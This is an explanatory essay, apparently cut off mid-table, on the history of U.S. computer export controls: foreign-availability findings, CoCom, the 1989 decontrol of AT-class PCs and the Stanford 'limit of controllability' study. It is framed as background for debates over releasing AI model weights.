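# Foreign availability and rising performance thresholds in computer export controls, and what they imply for releasing AI model weights

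## What a computer export control is and when a product counts as available abroad

An export control is a rule that requires government permission, usually a licence, before a product, software or technology goes to a foreign buyer or country. Governments control exports of weapons and of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Computers are a standard example, since the same machine can forecast weather and simulate a warhead. From the Cold War to the 2000s, the United States and its allies restricted sales of powerful computers, but they loosened the restrictions as comparable machines spread abroad, reasoning that a control achieves little once the buyer can get the same thing from someone else. People are making this argument again now that American officials have controlled exports of the chips that train artificial intelligence, starting in 2022, and extended the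 controls to AI models in 2025.

### How a control works

American officials restrict dual-use exports by item, country and recipient, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* (2010). The Commerce Department keeps a control list that describes each restricted product by its technical characteristics, and exporters have to compare their products with the entries. In the 1980s, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, the list had 240 entries over 128 pages, from metal-working machinery to rubber products. Some entries set numerical thresholds, such as one that covered pulse modulators (devices that deliver electricity in short bursts) with a peak power above 20 megawatts. Others were deliberately vague "basket" entries that covered new products not yet listed.

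The performance threshold is the level of computing power above which an exporter needs a licence. Officials have changed how they calculate computing power over the years.

Whether a listed product needs a licence depends on where it is going. In the 1980s the Commerce Department sorted countries into groups, with Hungary and Poland in one, the Soviet Union and the rest of Eastern Europe in another, and North Korea, Vietnam, Cambodia and Cuba in a third. Canada belonged to none, and most American goods could go there without a licence. For other destinations, an exporter used either a general licence, which allowed a type of sale without an application, or a validated licence, which required an application and covered one specific export. When people call a product "controlled", they usually mean that it needs a validated licence.

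The last part is the end user. Officials look at who will run the machine and for what, because a civilian buyer may pass it to an army. They also keep authority over the product after the sale, so a French firm that bought an American computer under a validated licence needed a new American licence to resell it. If a buyer diverted goods to significant military use, Congress required officials to refuse it further goods of that kind, even when it could buy them from another country.

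### CoCom and the reasons for controlling computers

Just after the Second World War, the United States had a near monopoly on advanced technology and could control exports more or less alone. It lost that ability as Western Europe and Japan rebuilt their industries, so in 1949 the allies created the Coordinating Committee, known as CoCom, to agree on controls against the Soviet bloc and China. They dissolved it in 1994.

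CoCom had no treaty behind it, could not punish anyone, and required unanimous decisions, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). Its members kept three lists of controlled goods, one for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods with military potential, which included computers. A government whose firm wanted to sell an embargoed item asked the other members for an exception at a weekly meeting in Paris, and usually got one. In 1977 the members rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. Computers accounted for well over half the value of the exceptions approved that year, partly because American firms were the preferred or only suppliers of so many models.

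The military case for the controls began with NATO governments' judgment that they could not match the Warsaw Pact in soldiers and conventional weapons. They relied instead on better technology, a strategy that the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) calls the "force multiplier". Computers helped engineers design weapons, including nuclear ones, helped intelligence agencies break codes, and ran the systems through which commanders follow and direct a battle. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that wanted to keep the controls, listed self-guided rockets, command and control systems and quieter submarines among the things that computers and other controlled technologies made possible.

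CoCom treated scarcity as part of what made a good strategic. The criteria its members adopted in 1978 for dual-use items covered "unique" technology that would significantly help an adversary's forces, and equipment that the controlled countries lacked so badly that they could not close the gap within a reasonable time in a war. A computer that the Soviet Union could buy in quantity elsewhere would be unlikely to meet either criterion.

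### The four elements of foreign availability

Foreign availability is the condition in which a controlled country can get a comparable product from sources outside the control, in enough quantity to make the control ineffective. In 1969 Congress required officials to justify controls on goods that adversaries could buy elsewhere. The *Export Administration Act of 1979* required the Secretary of Commerce to review availability continuously, and barred the Secretary from requiring a licence for any product that was available to a controlled country "in fact" from outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and of sufficient quality to make the licence requirement ineffective. Only the President could keep the control, by determining that its absence would harm national security.

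Part 768 of the export regulations, *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, defines when a product counts as available abroad. The regulations come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and administers the rules for dual-use items. A product must meet all four elements of the definition: it is comparable in quality to the controlled item, it is available in fact to the country in question, it comes from a non-U.S. source, and there is enough of it to make the U.S. control ineffective.

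A product is available in fact if the country makes it or can obtain it from a third country. BIS accepts ordinary commercial evidence, such as local advertisements, sales receipts, shipping documents, trade fair displays, and eyewitness accounts of the machine running. A written assurance from a foreign official that his government will not block the sale also helps. A prototype that nobody will sell would not count as available in fact.

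The source must be foreign, meaning a person outside American jurisdiction. Congress expressly counted CoCom partners as foreign sources, so a product sold by an ally could lead to the lifting of controls on a competing American product. BIS asks for the manufacturers' names, proof that they have no financial or administrative link to an American company, and a list of components with their origins. It asks about components because the United States claims authority over some foreign products that contain American parts. A foreign computer built around controlled American processors is therefore weak evidence of independent supply.

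The quantity requirement is demanding. For a controlled country, BIS defines a sufficient quantity as enough to meet that country's military needs, so that further American sales would add little to its military potential. A handful of machines in a university falls far short of that. To show sufficient quantity, an applicant can present evidence of serial production, foreign inventories, spare factory capacity, or an analysis of the world market covering five or six years of sales. It can also offer evidence that the country is not trying to buy the product in the West, presumably because a country that already had enough would not need to.

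To decide whether a foreign product is of comparable quality, BIS compares its function, technological approach, performance, ease of maintenance, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control with those of the American product. Useful evidence includes a sample of the foreign product, operating manuals for both products, records from users and a side-by-side evaluation by an independent laboratory. A foreign computer with the same specifications as an American one is not comparable if it is under repair for half the year.

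The standard of proof is fairly high. Congress required a written determination supported by reliable evidence and ruled out relying on an applicant's uncorroborated word. BIS adds that one piece of evidence will not usually establish even one element of foreign availability.

Under Part 768, a presidential override lasts six months, and the President can extend it by up to twelve more while American diplomats try to persuade the foreign government to stop the supply. If they fail, BIS has to drop the licence requirement for the destinations in question.

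The test applies only to controls that officials impose for national security reasons, not foreign policy reasons. Since 1996 it has also excluded encryption products that moved from the munitions list to the commercial one, so officials need not review whether those products are available abroad. Congress repealed most of the underlying statute, the 1979 Act, in August 2018, according to the U.S. Code. Part 768 was still in force in June 2026, still citing the repealed statute and naming Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as controlled countries. In the replacement law, set out in the U.S. Code's chapter *Export Control Reform* (2019), Congress described unilateral controls on widely available items as generally "less effective" and told the Commerce Department to set up a process for assessing availability, with "a mechanism to address that disparity". That is softer than the 1979 wording, which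 took away the power to require a licence.

### Findings and thresholds

A company can ask BIS for two kinds of assessment. In a decontrol assessment, BIS asks whether the product is so available that nobody should need a licence to send it to the country concerned. If BIS decontrols the product, every exporter benefits, and BIS must also decontrol similar items that do not exceed its technical level. A denied-licence assessment is for a firm whose application BIS has refused or means to refuse. If the firm succeeds, BIS approves the items, quantities and country in its application, but the control stays in place for everyone else. BIS will not let a series of small approvals add up to a quantity sufficient to defeat the control.

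The other way to relax a control is to raise the threshold for a whole class of products. Congress also provided for this in 1979 and called it "indexing". The Secretary could raise performance levels every year so that goods dropped off the list as they became obsolete for national security purposes. If another agency objected, the Secretary could keep the product on the list. Otherwise it came off.

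A finding of foreign availability requires someone to identify a particular foreign product and prove four things about it. Officials can raise a threshold without naming any foreign supplier, by judging that machines below a certain level no longer matter enough to license. They still consider foreign supply, because Congress told them to assess it whenever they reviewed the list, but it is one consideration among several. Officials can also tie the threshold to a stated reference, such as the best product that a rival can make, so that it moves when the reference does. Like a finding, such a *rolling threshold* can reflect what foreign producers are able to make, but it applies to a whole class of products.

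### One invented computer

Suppose an American firm makes a computer called the Larch, which performs at 1,500 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the American unit in the 1990s). The control threshold is 1,000 MTOPS. An oil company in a controlled country orders six, and BIS refuses the licence. The American firm then claims foreign availability, pointing to a rival machine from a manufacturer in a third country that has joined no control agreement.

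The rival has a sales office in the buyer's capital, and shipping papers show that ten of its machines arrived there last year, so the product is available in fact. The company designs its own processors, has no American owners and uses no controlled American parts, so the source is foreign. An independent laboratory runs both computers and finds their speed and reliability about equal, so the quality is comparable. But the factory builds forty machines a year, has promised thirty of them to customers at home, and has no room to expand. The Defense Department estimates that the buyer's armed forces could use four hundred, so the quantity is not sufficient.

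The claim meets three elements but fails on quantity, so the Larch stays under control. If the manufacturer opens a second factory, the answer may change, and BIS can then revise its finding.

The firm could argue that it should still get a licence for its six machines. Under the statute, the test is whether refusing that particular licence would be ineffective, and the oil company can probably buy six computers from the rival. But BIS measures quantity for a controlled country by military needs, and by that measure a supply of ten a year is too small, whether one order or the whole product is being assessed. The firm would most likely lose, though the statute and the regulation are not perfectly consistent on this point.

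Suppose instead that officials raise the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS. The Larch then needs no licence on performance grounds, and neither does any other computer below the new threshold, whoever makes it. Officials can make this change without assessing how many computers the rival can produce.

### Model weights and the question

An AI model consists largely of *weights*, the numbers it learns in training and needs in order to run, which developers store as files. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify on their own computers. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and usually lets customers use the model over the internet. The basic terms of American export law cover more than physical goods. An "item" can be software or technology, and an export can be a transmission "in any manner".

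When a developer or government considers releasing a model's weights, or declining to restrict them, someone will usually argue that people can already get similar capabilities elsewhere. Officials heard the same argument about computers for decades, and sometimes required proof. To judge how well it held up, we need to know what they accepted as proof, how often a control had already stopped working when they relaxed it, and how much of the reasoning applies when the product is a file rather than a computer.

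## The formal findings of foreign availability, 1979 to 1990

Congress made the foreign availability test binding in the late 1970s, just as relations with the Soviet Union were collapsing, according to Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (1991). After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the CoCom allies agreed not to propose exceptions for individual sales to the Soviet Union, and Reagan administration officials argued that Soviet weapons depended on Western technology. The Commerce Department did not create a unit to assess foreign availability until 1983, and it made its first finding that freed a product from controls in 1986, according to *Export Controls* (1988), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office.

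### How a finding moved through the government

Commerce could begin an assessment on its own initiative or in response to a claim from a firm applying for a licence, any other person or trade association, or a technical advisory committee. The Secretary of Commerce appointed each of these committees, made up of industry and government members, for a class of products. Of the 35 assessments that Commerce had begun by July 1987, ten came from industry submissions and seven from the committees.

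Commerce's analysts then had to show that a foreign product met all four elements: comparable quality, availability in fact, a non-U.S. source and sufficient quantity. They read product brochures and trade magazines, questioned manufacturers and users, used intelligence reports, visited foreign factories and went to trade fairs. From this they wrote a draft and sent it to the Defense Department for comment.

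Congress required Commerce to consult Defense but not to obtain its consent. As of the audit, Defense had often disputed drafts that found foreign availability but had never opposed one that found none. If the two departments still disagreed, the Under Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration could publish the finding anyway, and Defense could ask the President to keep the control on national security grounds. A President who kept the control had to publish his reasons and an estimate of the economic cost, and then negotiate with the governments whose firms were supplying the product. If those governments agreed to stop the supply, the American control would be effective again.

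A positive finding first freed sales to non-Communist countries, many of which also required licences. For sales to the Soviet bloc, the State Department had to take the case to CoCom, even though Commerce had investigated the bloc's own access to the product. The first product to go through this process was the automatic wafer saw, which cuts silicon wafers into chips. Commerce published its finding on 8 July 1986 and freed sales to non-Communist countries six days later, but sales to the bloc had to wait until March 1987. Clearing the cables instructing the American delegation to raise the matter took two of those eight months, because Commerce and Defense disagreed.

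### What Congress changed in 1985

Congress rewrote much of this procedure in the *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985*, mostly to make decontrol easier. Under the 1979 Act, an applicant's uncorroborated claim was not enough. From 1985, Commerce had to accept an applicant's written claim if reasonable evidence supported it, such as a foreign manufacturer's catalogue, a photograph or an eyewitness statement. Commerce could reject a supported claim only if reliable evidence, such as a physical examination, an expert opinion or intelligence, contradicted it.

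The amendments also limited the President's power to keep a control. In 1979 Congress had told him to "take steps to initiate negotiations" with the supplying countries but had set no deadline, so he could in principle keep a useless control indefinitely during the talks. In 1985 it added the six-month deadline. He could extend it by twelve months only if he certified to Congress that the talks were progressing and that lifting the control would harm national security.

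Congress also required Commerce to act within 90 days when a technical advisory committee certified that a product was available abroad. Commerce had to lift the licence requirement, recommend negotiations to the President, or report that the claim was wrong. Congress also told Commerce to set up an Office of Foreign Availability and to issue regulations on how it would decide whether a product was available abroad.

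Two of the changes helped the opponents of decontrol. Congress named the Secretary of Defense as an official Commerce had to consult, and it replaced "sufficient quality" with "comparable quality" in the test. A cruder foreign machine could previously count if it was good enough to defeat the purpose of the control, but now it had to be similar to the American one.

### The 1988 audit

To see how well this worked, GAO traced the key dates of all 35 assessments that Commerce had begun by July 1987. It studied the evidence in seven of the 19 cases for which Commerce had finished a draft, examined Defense's evidence in two cases, and interviewed officials and companies. It did not judge whether Commerce's conclusions were correct.

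Commerce had completed nine of the 35. It had freed two products, the wafer saws and a type of infrared laser detector. In three cases, including floppy disks, it decided that the existing rules did not require a licence. In the other four, including Winchester disk drives (an early kind of hard disk), it found no foreign availability.

| What GAO measured, in months | Cases | Mean | Median | Range |
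|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed assessments, start to publication | 9 | 16 | 12 | 6–28 |
| Assessments still open in July 1987 | 26 | 10 | 7 | 1–47 |
| Gathering evidence and writing the draft | 19 | 8 | 7 | 1–28 |
| Defense's first review and reply | 16 | 2 | 1 | 1–7 |
| From Defense's reply to publication | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1–6 |

Commerce took 16 months on average to complete a case, against an intended 90 days. That average probably understates the delays because it excludes unfinished cases, one of which had been open for almost four years. Commerce objected that the statute's 90-day limit applied only to claims from advisory committees. But its own regulations set the same standard for industry submissions, and the seven committee cases had taken eight months on average, counting three that were still open.

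Gathering evidence took most of the time. A foreign product's manufacturer and its Soviet buyers knew most about its components, sales and output, but neither had much reason to tell the American government. Commerce had few analysts and often waited weeks or months for replies from companies and embassies, so it used what evidence it could get. For example, to establish that a product came from a non-U.S. source, it searched its licensing records and asked American manufacturers, then assumed that the product qualified unless it found clear evidence of controlled American parts. The auditors thought that Commerce had generally used the best evidence realistically available, and that this was consistent with what Congress had said it would accept.

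The auditors also concluded that Commerce was reluctant to publish a finding when Defense disagreed. Commerce had not finished ten cases in which Defense had replied, and its drafts had found foreign availability in all ten. One case had been waiting more than three years since Defense's reply and two others more than two years, though in five the reply had arrived only that May or July. But Commerce published two negative findings within a month of hearing from Defense. Commerce denied any reluctance and said it was giving Defense's arguments full consideration. The auditors replied that the delays were sufficient evidence of reluctance, and that Commerce had itself asked Congress to specify that it did not need other agencies' approval. The numbers are small, and Commerce could not control some of the delay while the White House considered a case, but the pattern is hard to explain without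 such reluctance.

The two departments also shared evidence poorly. Commerce let Defense read its files at Commerce's offices, but Defense said it lacked the staff and wanted photocopies, which Commerce declined to make. The Energy Department accepted the same offer and sent people to copy a whole safe of material on foreign computers. Commerce complained that Defense never volunteered information and refused specific requests. In the two disputed cases the auditors examined, Defense's evidence was generally inconclusive and came mainly from its own engineers and consultants. These problems mattered more after 1985, because a documented claim of foreign availability now stood unless someone contradicted it with reliable evidence.

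Defense asked the President to override Commerce in four cases, and the White House took four months to consider them. In June 1987 the President declined in three of them, which concerned jig grinders (precision machine tools), wire bonders (machines that connect chips to their packages) and 16-bit microcomputers. According to Commerce, these were the first White House decisions of this kind, and Defense then asked for reconsideration. CoCom lifted its control on the 16-bit computers that October as part of a wider review. At the time of the audit, Commerce had still not published a finding for them or freed sales to non-Communist countries, because its lawyers and Defense were holding up the notice over complicated wording.

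By then both houses of Congress had passed bills setting deadlines for Commerce to decide licence applicants' claims of foreign availability, 180 days in the House version and 120 in the Senate's. If Commerce missed the deadline, the exporter would no longer need a licence. Defense objected that a strategic product could then go to the Soviet bloc merely because officials had not finished studying it.

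### The AT-class computers

IBM released its AT personal computer, a 16-bit machine, in 1984, and many other companies sold machines that ran the same software. American manufacturers wanted to sell theirs more freely. Lachica (1987), in *U.S. Mulls Easing 16-Bit Computer Export Controls*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that they had asked the Commerce Department to survey the foreign supply of 16-bit machines. The article also quoted a Pentagon official who saw a consensus that such computers might no longer need licences. But the AT remained under control for another two years, while the Defense Department argued in an 18-month interagency review that it should stay there.

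On 18 July 1989, Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced a finding of foreign availability. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Eases Curbs on Computer Exports to East Bloc* (1989) listed the Apple Macintosh Plus, IBM's PS/2 and machines compatible with the AT among the models covered. Commerce lifted the licence requirement for exports to non-Communist countries and said it would recommend that CoCom do the same for the Soviet bloc.

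Commerce based its finding on the large number of foreign suppliers. Physics Today's *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports* reported that Mosbacher had counted 70 vendors in 11 countries outside CoCom, and that the bloc had obtained computers made in Taiwan, India, Brazil and China. Two bloc countries, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, were already assembling AT-compatible machines. In the Los Angeles Times's *Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets* (1989), a Commerce official said that in these circumstances "it's silly to recommend against U.S. sales to Eastern Europe". Dataquest, a market research firm, provided independent evidence for part of this in its June 1989 directory *Taiwanese PC Manufacturers*, which listed AT-compatible models from Taipei companies such as Auto Computer.

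Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told reporters the day after the announcement that the decision would give the Soviet bloc "significant capabilities they do not now possess". He said he would have preferred to decontrol only less sophisticated computers. Former and current Pentagon officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet military could link the machines into large networks for research, logistics and communications. One former official said that American forces used the Apple II, a comparatively modest computer, to help plan the targeting of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe.

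Cheney could not stop the decision because Mosbacher could issue a finding on his own authority, whereas a formal change of policy would have needed the Pentagon's approval. Officials said that he had issued this one without notifying the President or Defense in advance. The White House then announced that President Bush supported him. Commerce had evidently become less hesitant since the audit.

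Hardly anyone could deny that the computers were available in fact, since factories inside the bloc were assembling them. Whether they came from a foreign source was less certain than it looked. According to COMPUTE!'s *PC Glasnost* (1989), most of the machines covered used Intel's 80286 processor or an equivalent, so Defense could have asked how many of the foreign computers depended on American chips. It does not seem to have made this argument in public. On quality, Cheney did not claim that foreign AT-compatible machines were much worse than American ones. The disagreement was mainly about how far up the range of machines the finding should reach.

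The dispute was mostly about quantity. Cheney's complaint makes sense only if the bloc did not yet have enough of these machines, and the point about networks also depends on quantity, since a network needs many computers. Commerce reportedly answered with a count of vendors and countries. Seventy vendors suggest a large supply, but neither Physics Today nor the Los Angeles Times gave figures for output or sales, and a vendor might sell the bloc ten machines a year or ten thousand. Under the regulations, the question was whether foreign supply could meet the bloc's military needs. Commerce had told the auditors two years earlier that this element was difficult to interpret.

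There was some evidence that supply would grow. Physics Today described a $450 million contract under which a British firm, Simon-Carves, was building a factory in Soviet Armenia that might make 25,000 microcomputers a year. These were industrial machines of the kind used to control assembly-line robots, and the factory was not due to open until 1991. American officials had asked the British government to submit the deal to CoCom, but the British had refused.

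Cheney's point about military uses did not concern any of the four elements, since a computer can be useful to an army and also easy to buy from Taiwan. In that situation the President could legally keep the control, but Bush had declined to do so.

CoCom went further than Mosbacher had. The United States had been the only one of CoCom's 17 members to object to these sales, and some European governments wanted to free much more. *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold* (Lachica, 1989) reported that CoCom's review added laptops to the computers that could be sold, which Commerce had left out in July at the Pentagon's insistence, and raised the limit from IBM's PS/2 Model 30 to the Model 50. The final order took effect on 15 August, less than a month after the announcement, and covered China as well as the Soviet bloc.

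The order covered only computers meant for normal office or home use, with main memory of up to 39 megabits (about 5 megabytes) and total storage of up to 1,320 megabits (165 megabytes). Powerful graphics workstations and military versions of portable computers stayed under export control. Exporters also had to ship complete systems, so that buyers could not order parts and use them for non-civilian work.

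### Arguments for and against the test

Supporters of the test argued that controls on widely available goods cost American firms sales without denying the Soviet military anything. Companies had complained of this for years, and the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported the complaint again a week before the AT decision, when Commerce relaxed other computer controls. Dropping such controls also frees licensing officials to work on more sensitive cases. Mosbacher thought the control system would be stronger without restrictions that scientists and businessmen regarded as futile. A National Research Council panel had recommended in December 1988 that the government decontrol most computers but keep controls on supercomputers of compelling military importance, and Commerce sources said the recommendation had influenced him.

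Critics could reasonably object that the evidence was weak. Commerce sometimes treated the absence of evidence as proof of foreign origin, and its public case on AT-class machines rested on a count of sellers. Commerce replied that it never had complete information and had to use judgment in weighing what it had. This is partly fair, because a rule that required Soviet purchasing records would never lead to any product being decontrolled. But the evidence still had to support the particular claim Commerce was making, and a catalogue shows very little about how many machines foreign sellers could supply.

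Another worry was that officials might treat a poor clone as equal to an American computer, although the test covered reliability and maintenance as well as specifications. It is unclear whether Commerce checked these thoroughly in 1989. Mosbacher's evidence also included embargoed American models that had reached the bloc. These showed that the control leaked, but because they were American-made, they were not evidence that a foreign manufacturer could have supplied an equivalent.

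Critics also suspected that decontrol had more to do with pressure from sellers than with evidence. McLaughlin's Heritage Foundation paper, *Controls Still Needed on High Technology Exports to the U.S.S.R* (1990), named IBM, Digital Equipment and AT&T among the companies pressing for looser controls, along with the West German government. Sellers did have an interest, and they supplied much of the information. But Commerce rejected four of the nine claims it had finished assessing by July 1987, and most assessments did not come from industry. Evidence from an interested company can also be sound, as long as somebody checks it. The 1985 amendments relied on other agencies to do that, and the audit suggests that they often did it badly.

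Another Defense objection was that the test undermined American diplomacy. The United States would press its allies to control a product and then suddenly ask them to lift the controls, which made them question its motives. Defense also wanted Commerce to stop counting a country as a foreign source once that country had agreed to controls like CoCom's. That seems sensible where the agreement holds, but a country's firms may keep selling after it signs.

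By 1990, officials were lifting export controls on computers on a much larger scale, without proving foreign availability product by product. In May, the Bush administration proposed removing controls on all computers with a processing data rate (a measure of computing speed) below 275 megabits per second. This would free most off-the-shelf personal computers for export to every destination, according to the White House fact sheet reproduced by The American Presidency Project. Civilian buyers would also get favourable treatment on machines up to 550 megabits per second, the limit that already applied to licences for China. CoCom adopted the proposal in June, according to McLaughlin.

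## The Stanford study and the 1996 computer rule

CoCom's 1990 reform dealt mostly with personal computers and other mass-market machines. The fastest computers came under a separate arrangement between the United States and Japan, the two countries whose companies were the main suppliers. Japanese firms had begun to compete seriously with American supercomputer makers in the early 1980s, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to control these exports jointly under the Supercomputer Control Regime.

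At first the supercomputer controls had no published rules. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) reports that the governments kept a list of the ten or so most powerful machines and applied the controls to any new machine that exceeded 100 megaflops (100 million calculations a second on numbers with decimal points). The Commerce Department then worked out with the manufacturer which safeguards the buyer had to accept, such as round-the-clock surveillance, audits of the computer's activity records or limits on who could use it. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) argued that this worked until the mid to late 1980s because supercomputers were large, few in number and dependent on the maker for support, so it was hard to acquire or run one in secret. But American companies complained that the Japanese government was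 more lenient with its own firms.

In 1988 Congress required Commerce to publish a definition of a supercomputer. Commerce first proposed 160 megaflops, the theoretical peak of the mid-1970s Cray-1. The two governments settled the matter only in June 1991, when they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS, using a new measure called composite theoretical performance. In May of that year, according to Johnston, CoCom's members had judged that the best computers available outside their countries reached 26 MTOPS. Exports above 195 MTOPS needed safeguards, which were minimal for Britain or France, while a country like Iran could expect a refusal. Each government had 30 days to review the other's licence applications.

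That threshold lasted less than three years, because desktop workstations soon became fast enough to count as supercomputers under it. When Bill Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's products now exceeded it. In September his administration announced that it wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS. It needed Japan's agreement, and the two governments settled on 1,500, which Commerce adopted in February 1994. Johnston attributes the lower figure to lobbying by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

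### Tying the threshold to the state of the art

The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) had already proposed a way to avoid this repeated bargaining. It criticized officials for still applying supercomputer controls at 100 megaflops when desktop computers would probably pass that speed within the year. The number of sites to police would then rise from a few hundred to tens of thousands, more than any agency could manage.

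They suggested that officials seriously consider a relative threshold, an idea from a 1988 National Research Council report. Officials would control only the most powerful *n* per cent of computers, as measured by standard benchmark tests. If *n* were 5, a machine in the top 5 per cent one year might fall out of it the next without any new regulation. The subpanel did not choose a value for *n*, but it wanted the threshold to be higher for countries of moderate concern than for those of significant concern.

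This would have been a rolling threshold tied to the best computers on the market. It would have kept up with the technology, but it would not have directly reflected what a controlled country could obtain. If American computers had improved quickly while the Soviet Union's sources of supply had not, the rising threshold would still have decontrolled machines that Soviet buyers could not get elsewhere.

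The subpanel dealt with availability separately, by sorting products according to how easily officials could control them. It called a computer a commodity, and thought controls on it pointless, if it met six of eight conditions. These included a million units produced worldwide, a price under $25,000, a volume under one cubic metre, makers in at least two countries outside CoCom, and no need for the manufacturer's own maintenance. Supercomputers were the easiest to control, because their makers built them by the tens or hundreds, could identify each by serial number, and serviced them for years. The subpanel therefore thought governments could protect them individually behind what it called "high walls". For products in between, it proposed automatic decontrol after a set period unless an agency objected. The period might be two years for something costing $4,000 or less and ten years for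 something costing $1 million or more.

The subpanel was critical of formal findings of foreign availability. Terms such as "sufficient quantity" had no satisfactory working definition, so each agency interpreted them to suit its own concerns. The 1989 dispute over AT-class computers supports this. The subpanel wanted officials to ask whether a product had become, or was about to become, a commodity, instead of waiting for evidence that a controlled country was already using it.

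### How the Stanford study found the limit of controllability

Seymour Goodman, who chaired the subpanel, took this further in 1995, when the administration was again reviewing its computer controls. The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Arms Control, and Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart had about three months to do it. They wanted a method that officials could repeat every year with new data, because officials had tended to put off reviews until industry pressure forced one.

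Goodman and colleagues began with three premises that have to hold if controls on powerful computers are to make sense:

1. There are problems of great importance to national security that people cannot solve, or can solve only in a badly degraded form, without such computers.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
3. The computers have features that make effective control possible.

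The first two are needed to justify a control, and the third to enforce it. The authors thought all three had held during the Cold War. To find out whether this was still true, they looked for a range of thresholds that would satisfy all three, with a lower bound set by what officials could control and an upper bound set by what military users needed.

The lower bound is the limit of controllability, the performance level below which machines are too common, cheap or easily combined for a control to work. The Stanford study defined it as the higher of two performance levels. The first was that of the most powerful Western computer that governments could not realistically keep from a determined buyer. The second was that of the best computers that countries of concern were building or getting from suppliers outside the control.

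Whether officials can control a Western computer depends partly on how many have been sold, because a maker can track fifty machines but not fifty thousand. A computer that fills a room is also harder to smuggle than one that fits under a desk, and a low entry price brings in more buyers. A maker that sells directly and has to send its engineers to install and repair the machine knows where it is, but if dealers sell it, the maker may never learn who the final customer was. The Stanford study also allowed up to two years for a market to mature after a product came out. By then owners are replacing their first machines, and the original vendor may not know where the old ones go.

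Upgrading was a newer problem. Many powerful computers of the 1990s used ordinary microprocessors, and owners could raise their performance by adding processor boards, sometimes without the maker's help or knowledge. A buyer could therefore order a small version that needed no licence and upgrade it later.

Buyers could also link many small computers or processors together. In *High-Performance Computing*, the American and Russian specialists Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) found that buyers could easily assemble several hundred transputers, British microprocessors designed to be linked, using commercially available boards and standard software. Larger systems were much harder to build, mostly because of the software. Intel had spent hundreds of man-years on the programs that ran its parallel computers, and without them the hardware was "all but useless". In the 1995 study, the Stanford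 authors gave little weight to clusters and networks beyond what the existing rules covered, which probably made their estimate of the limit somewhat low. They said that any longer-term analysis should give clusters and networks more weight.

The Stanford study put the limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, three times the threshold then in force. It projected that the limit would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

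### Comparing the limit with military needs

For the upper bound, Goodman and colleagues asked people who ran military computing projects for the smallest computer that would do the job, and looked up its rating in MTOPS. They also used a Defense Department database of about 700 applications. The minimum often depended on how soon the answer was needed, since a code-breaker with a 24-hour deadline gets little from a computer that takes a week. It was also often well below what people used. The designers of the F-22 fighter worked on powerful computers but could have managed with much less, so a control on supercomputers would not stop another country from doing the same calculations.

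The Stanford study depicts each application as a stalactite whose tip marks the minimum computing power it needs. The limit of controllability rises towards the tips from below. Once it passes a tip, export controls can no longer deny anyone enough computing power for that application. The tips also move down as programmers find more efficient methods.

The Stanford study found one group of research and development applications that started at roughly 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations that started at about 10,000. The military group included detailed weather forecasting for military use, battlefield surveillance, defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, and the design of acoustic sensors.

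A cautious official would set the threshold just above the limit of controllability, at about 5,000 MTOPS, to control everything that could be controlled. Another might set it just below 7,000, since computers between those levels seemed to matter little to the military. An official who also cared about sales might go higher still if the market for machines at that level was large and only a few military applications would lose protection. The study recommended staying near one of the two bounds, depending on how much caution the applications deserved, and reviewing both at least once a year.

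But the authors forecast that the range would soon close, with the limit passing the 7,000 group by 1997 and the 10,000 group before 2000. They conjectured that most national security applications could already run on uncontrollable computers, or would be able to by the end of the decade. Only new applications with much higher requirements could then justify a control, and they were not sure that the ones they had examined were as compelling as the nuclear, code-breaking and anti-submarine work of the Cold War.

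Unlike foreign availability, the limit of controllability does not depend on a foreign supplier. A computer can be uncontrollable even if every unit is made in the United States, as long as enough units are spread among enough owners. The Stanford method therefore counted leakage of American machines as a reason to relax the control. This makes the method more realistic about what a control can achieve, but it also lets officials create the condition that justifies decontrol, because licensing a machine more freely makes it more common.

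Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in April 1998. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* applied the same three premises and concluded that controls on computer hardware were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". There were plenty of military applications, but it was increasingly hard to find one that gave a strong reason for the control. Such an application had to be extremely important, a country of concern had to be likely to pursue it effectively, and a lack of controllable computers had to severely hinder it.

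Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, announced the new study as confirmation of the old one. It said the 1995 study had correctly predicted that computers of more than 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. But the 1995 study had made a much stronger prediction, that anything up to about 7,500 MTOPS would be uncontrollable by then. A correct prediction about 2,000 MTOPS does not show that the study was right about 7,000.

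### The January 1996 rule

President Clinton announced new computer export controls in October 1995, and they took effect in January 1996. Officials divided the world into four tiers, each with its own thresholds, instead of setting a single threshold for supercomputers. They assigned each country to a tier using six criteria: its weapons programmes, its membership of non-proliferation agreements, the quality of its export controls, its relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions, and its licensing history. GAO described the resulting system in a 1998 report on the decision.

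| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, Poland and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
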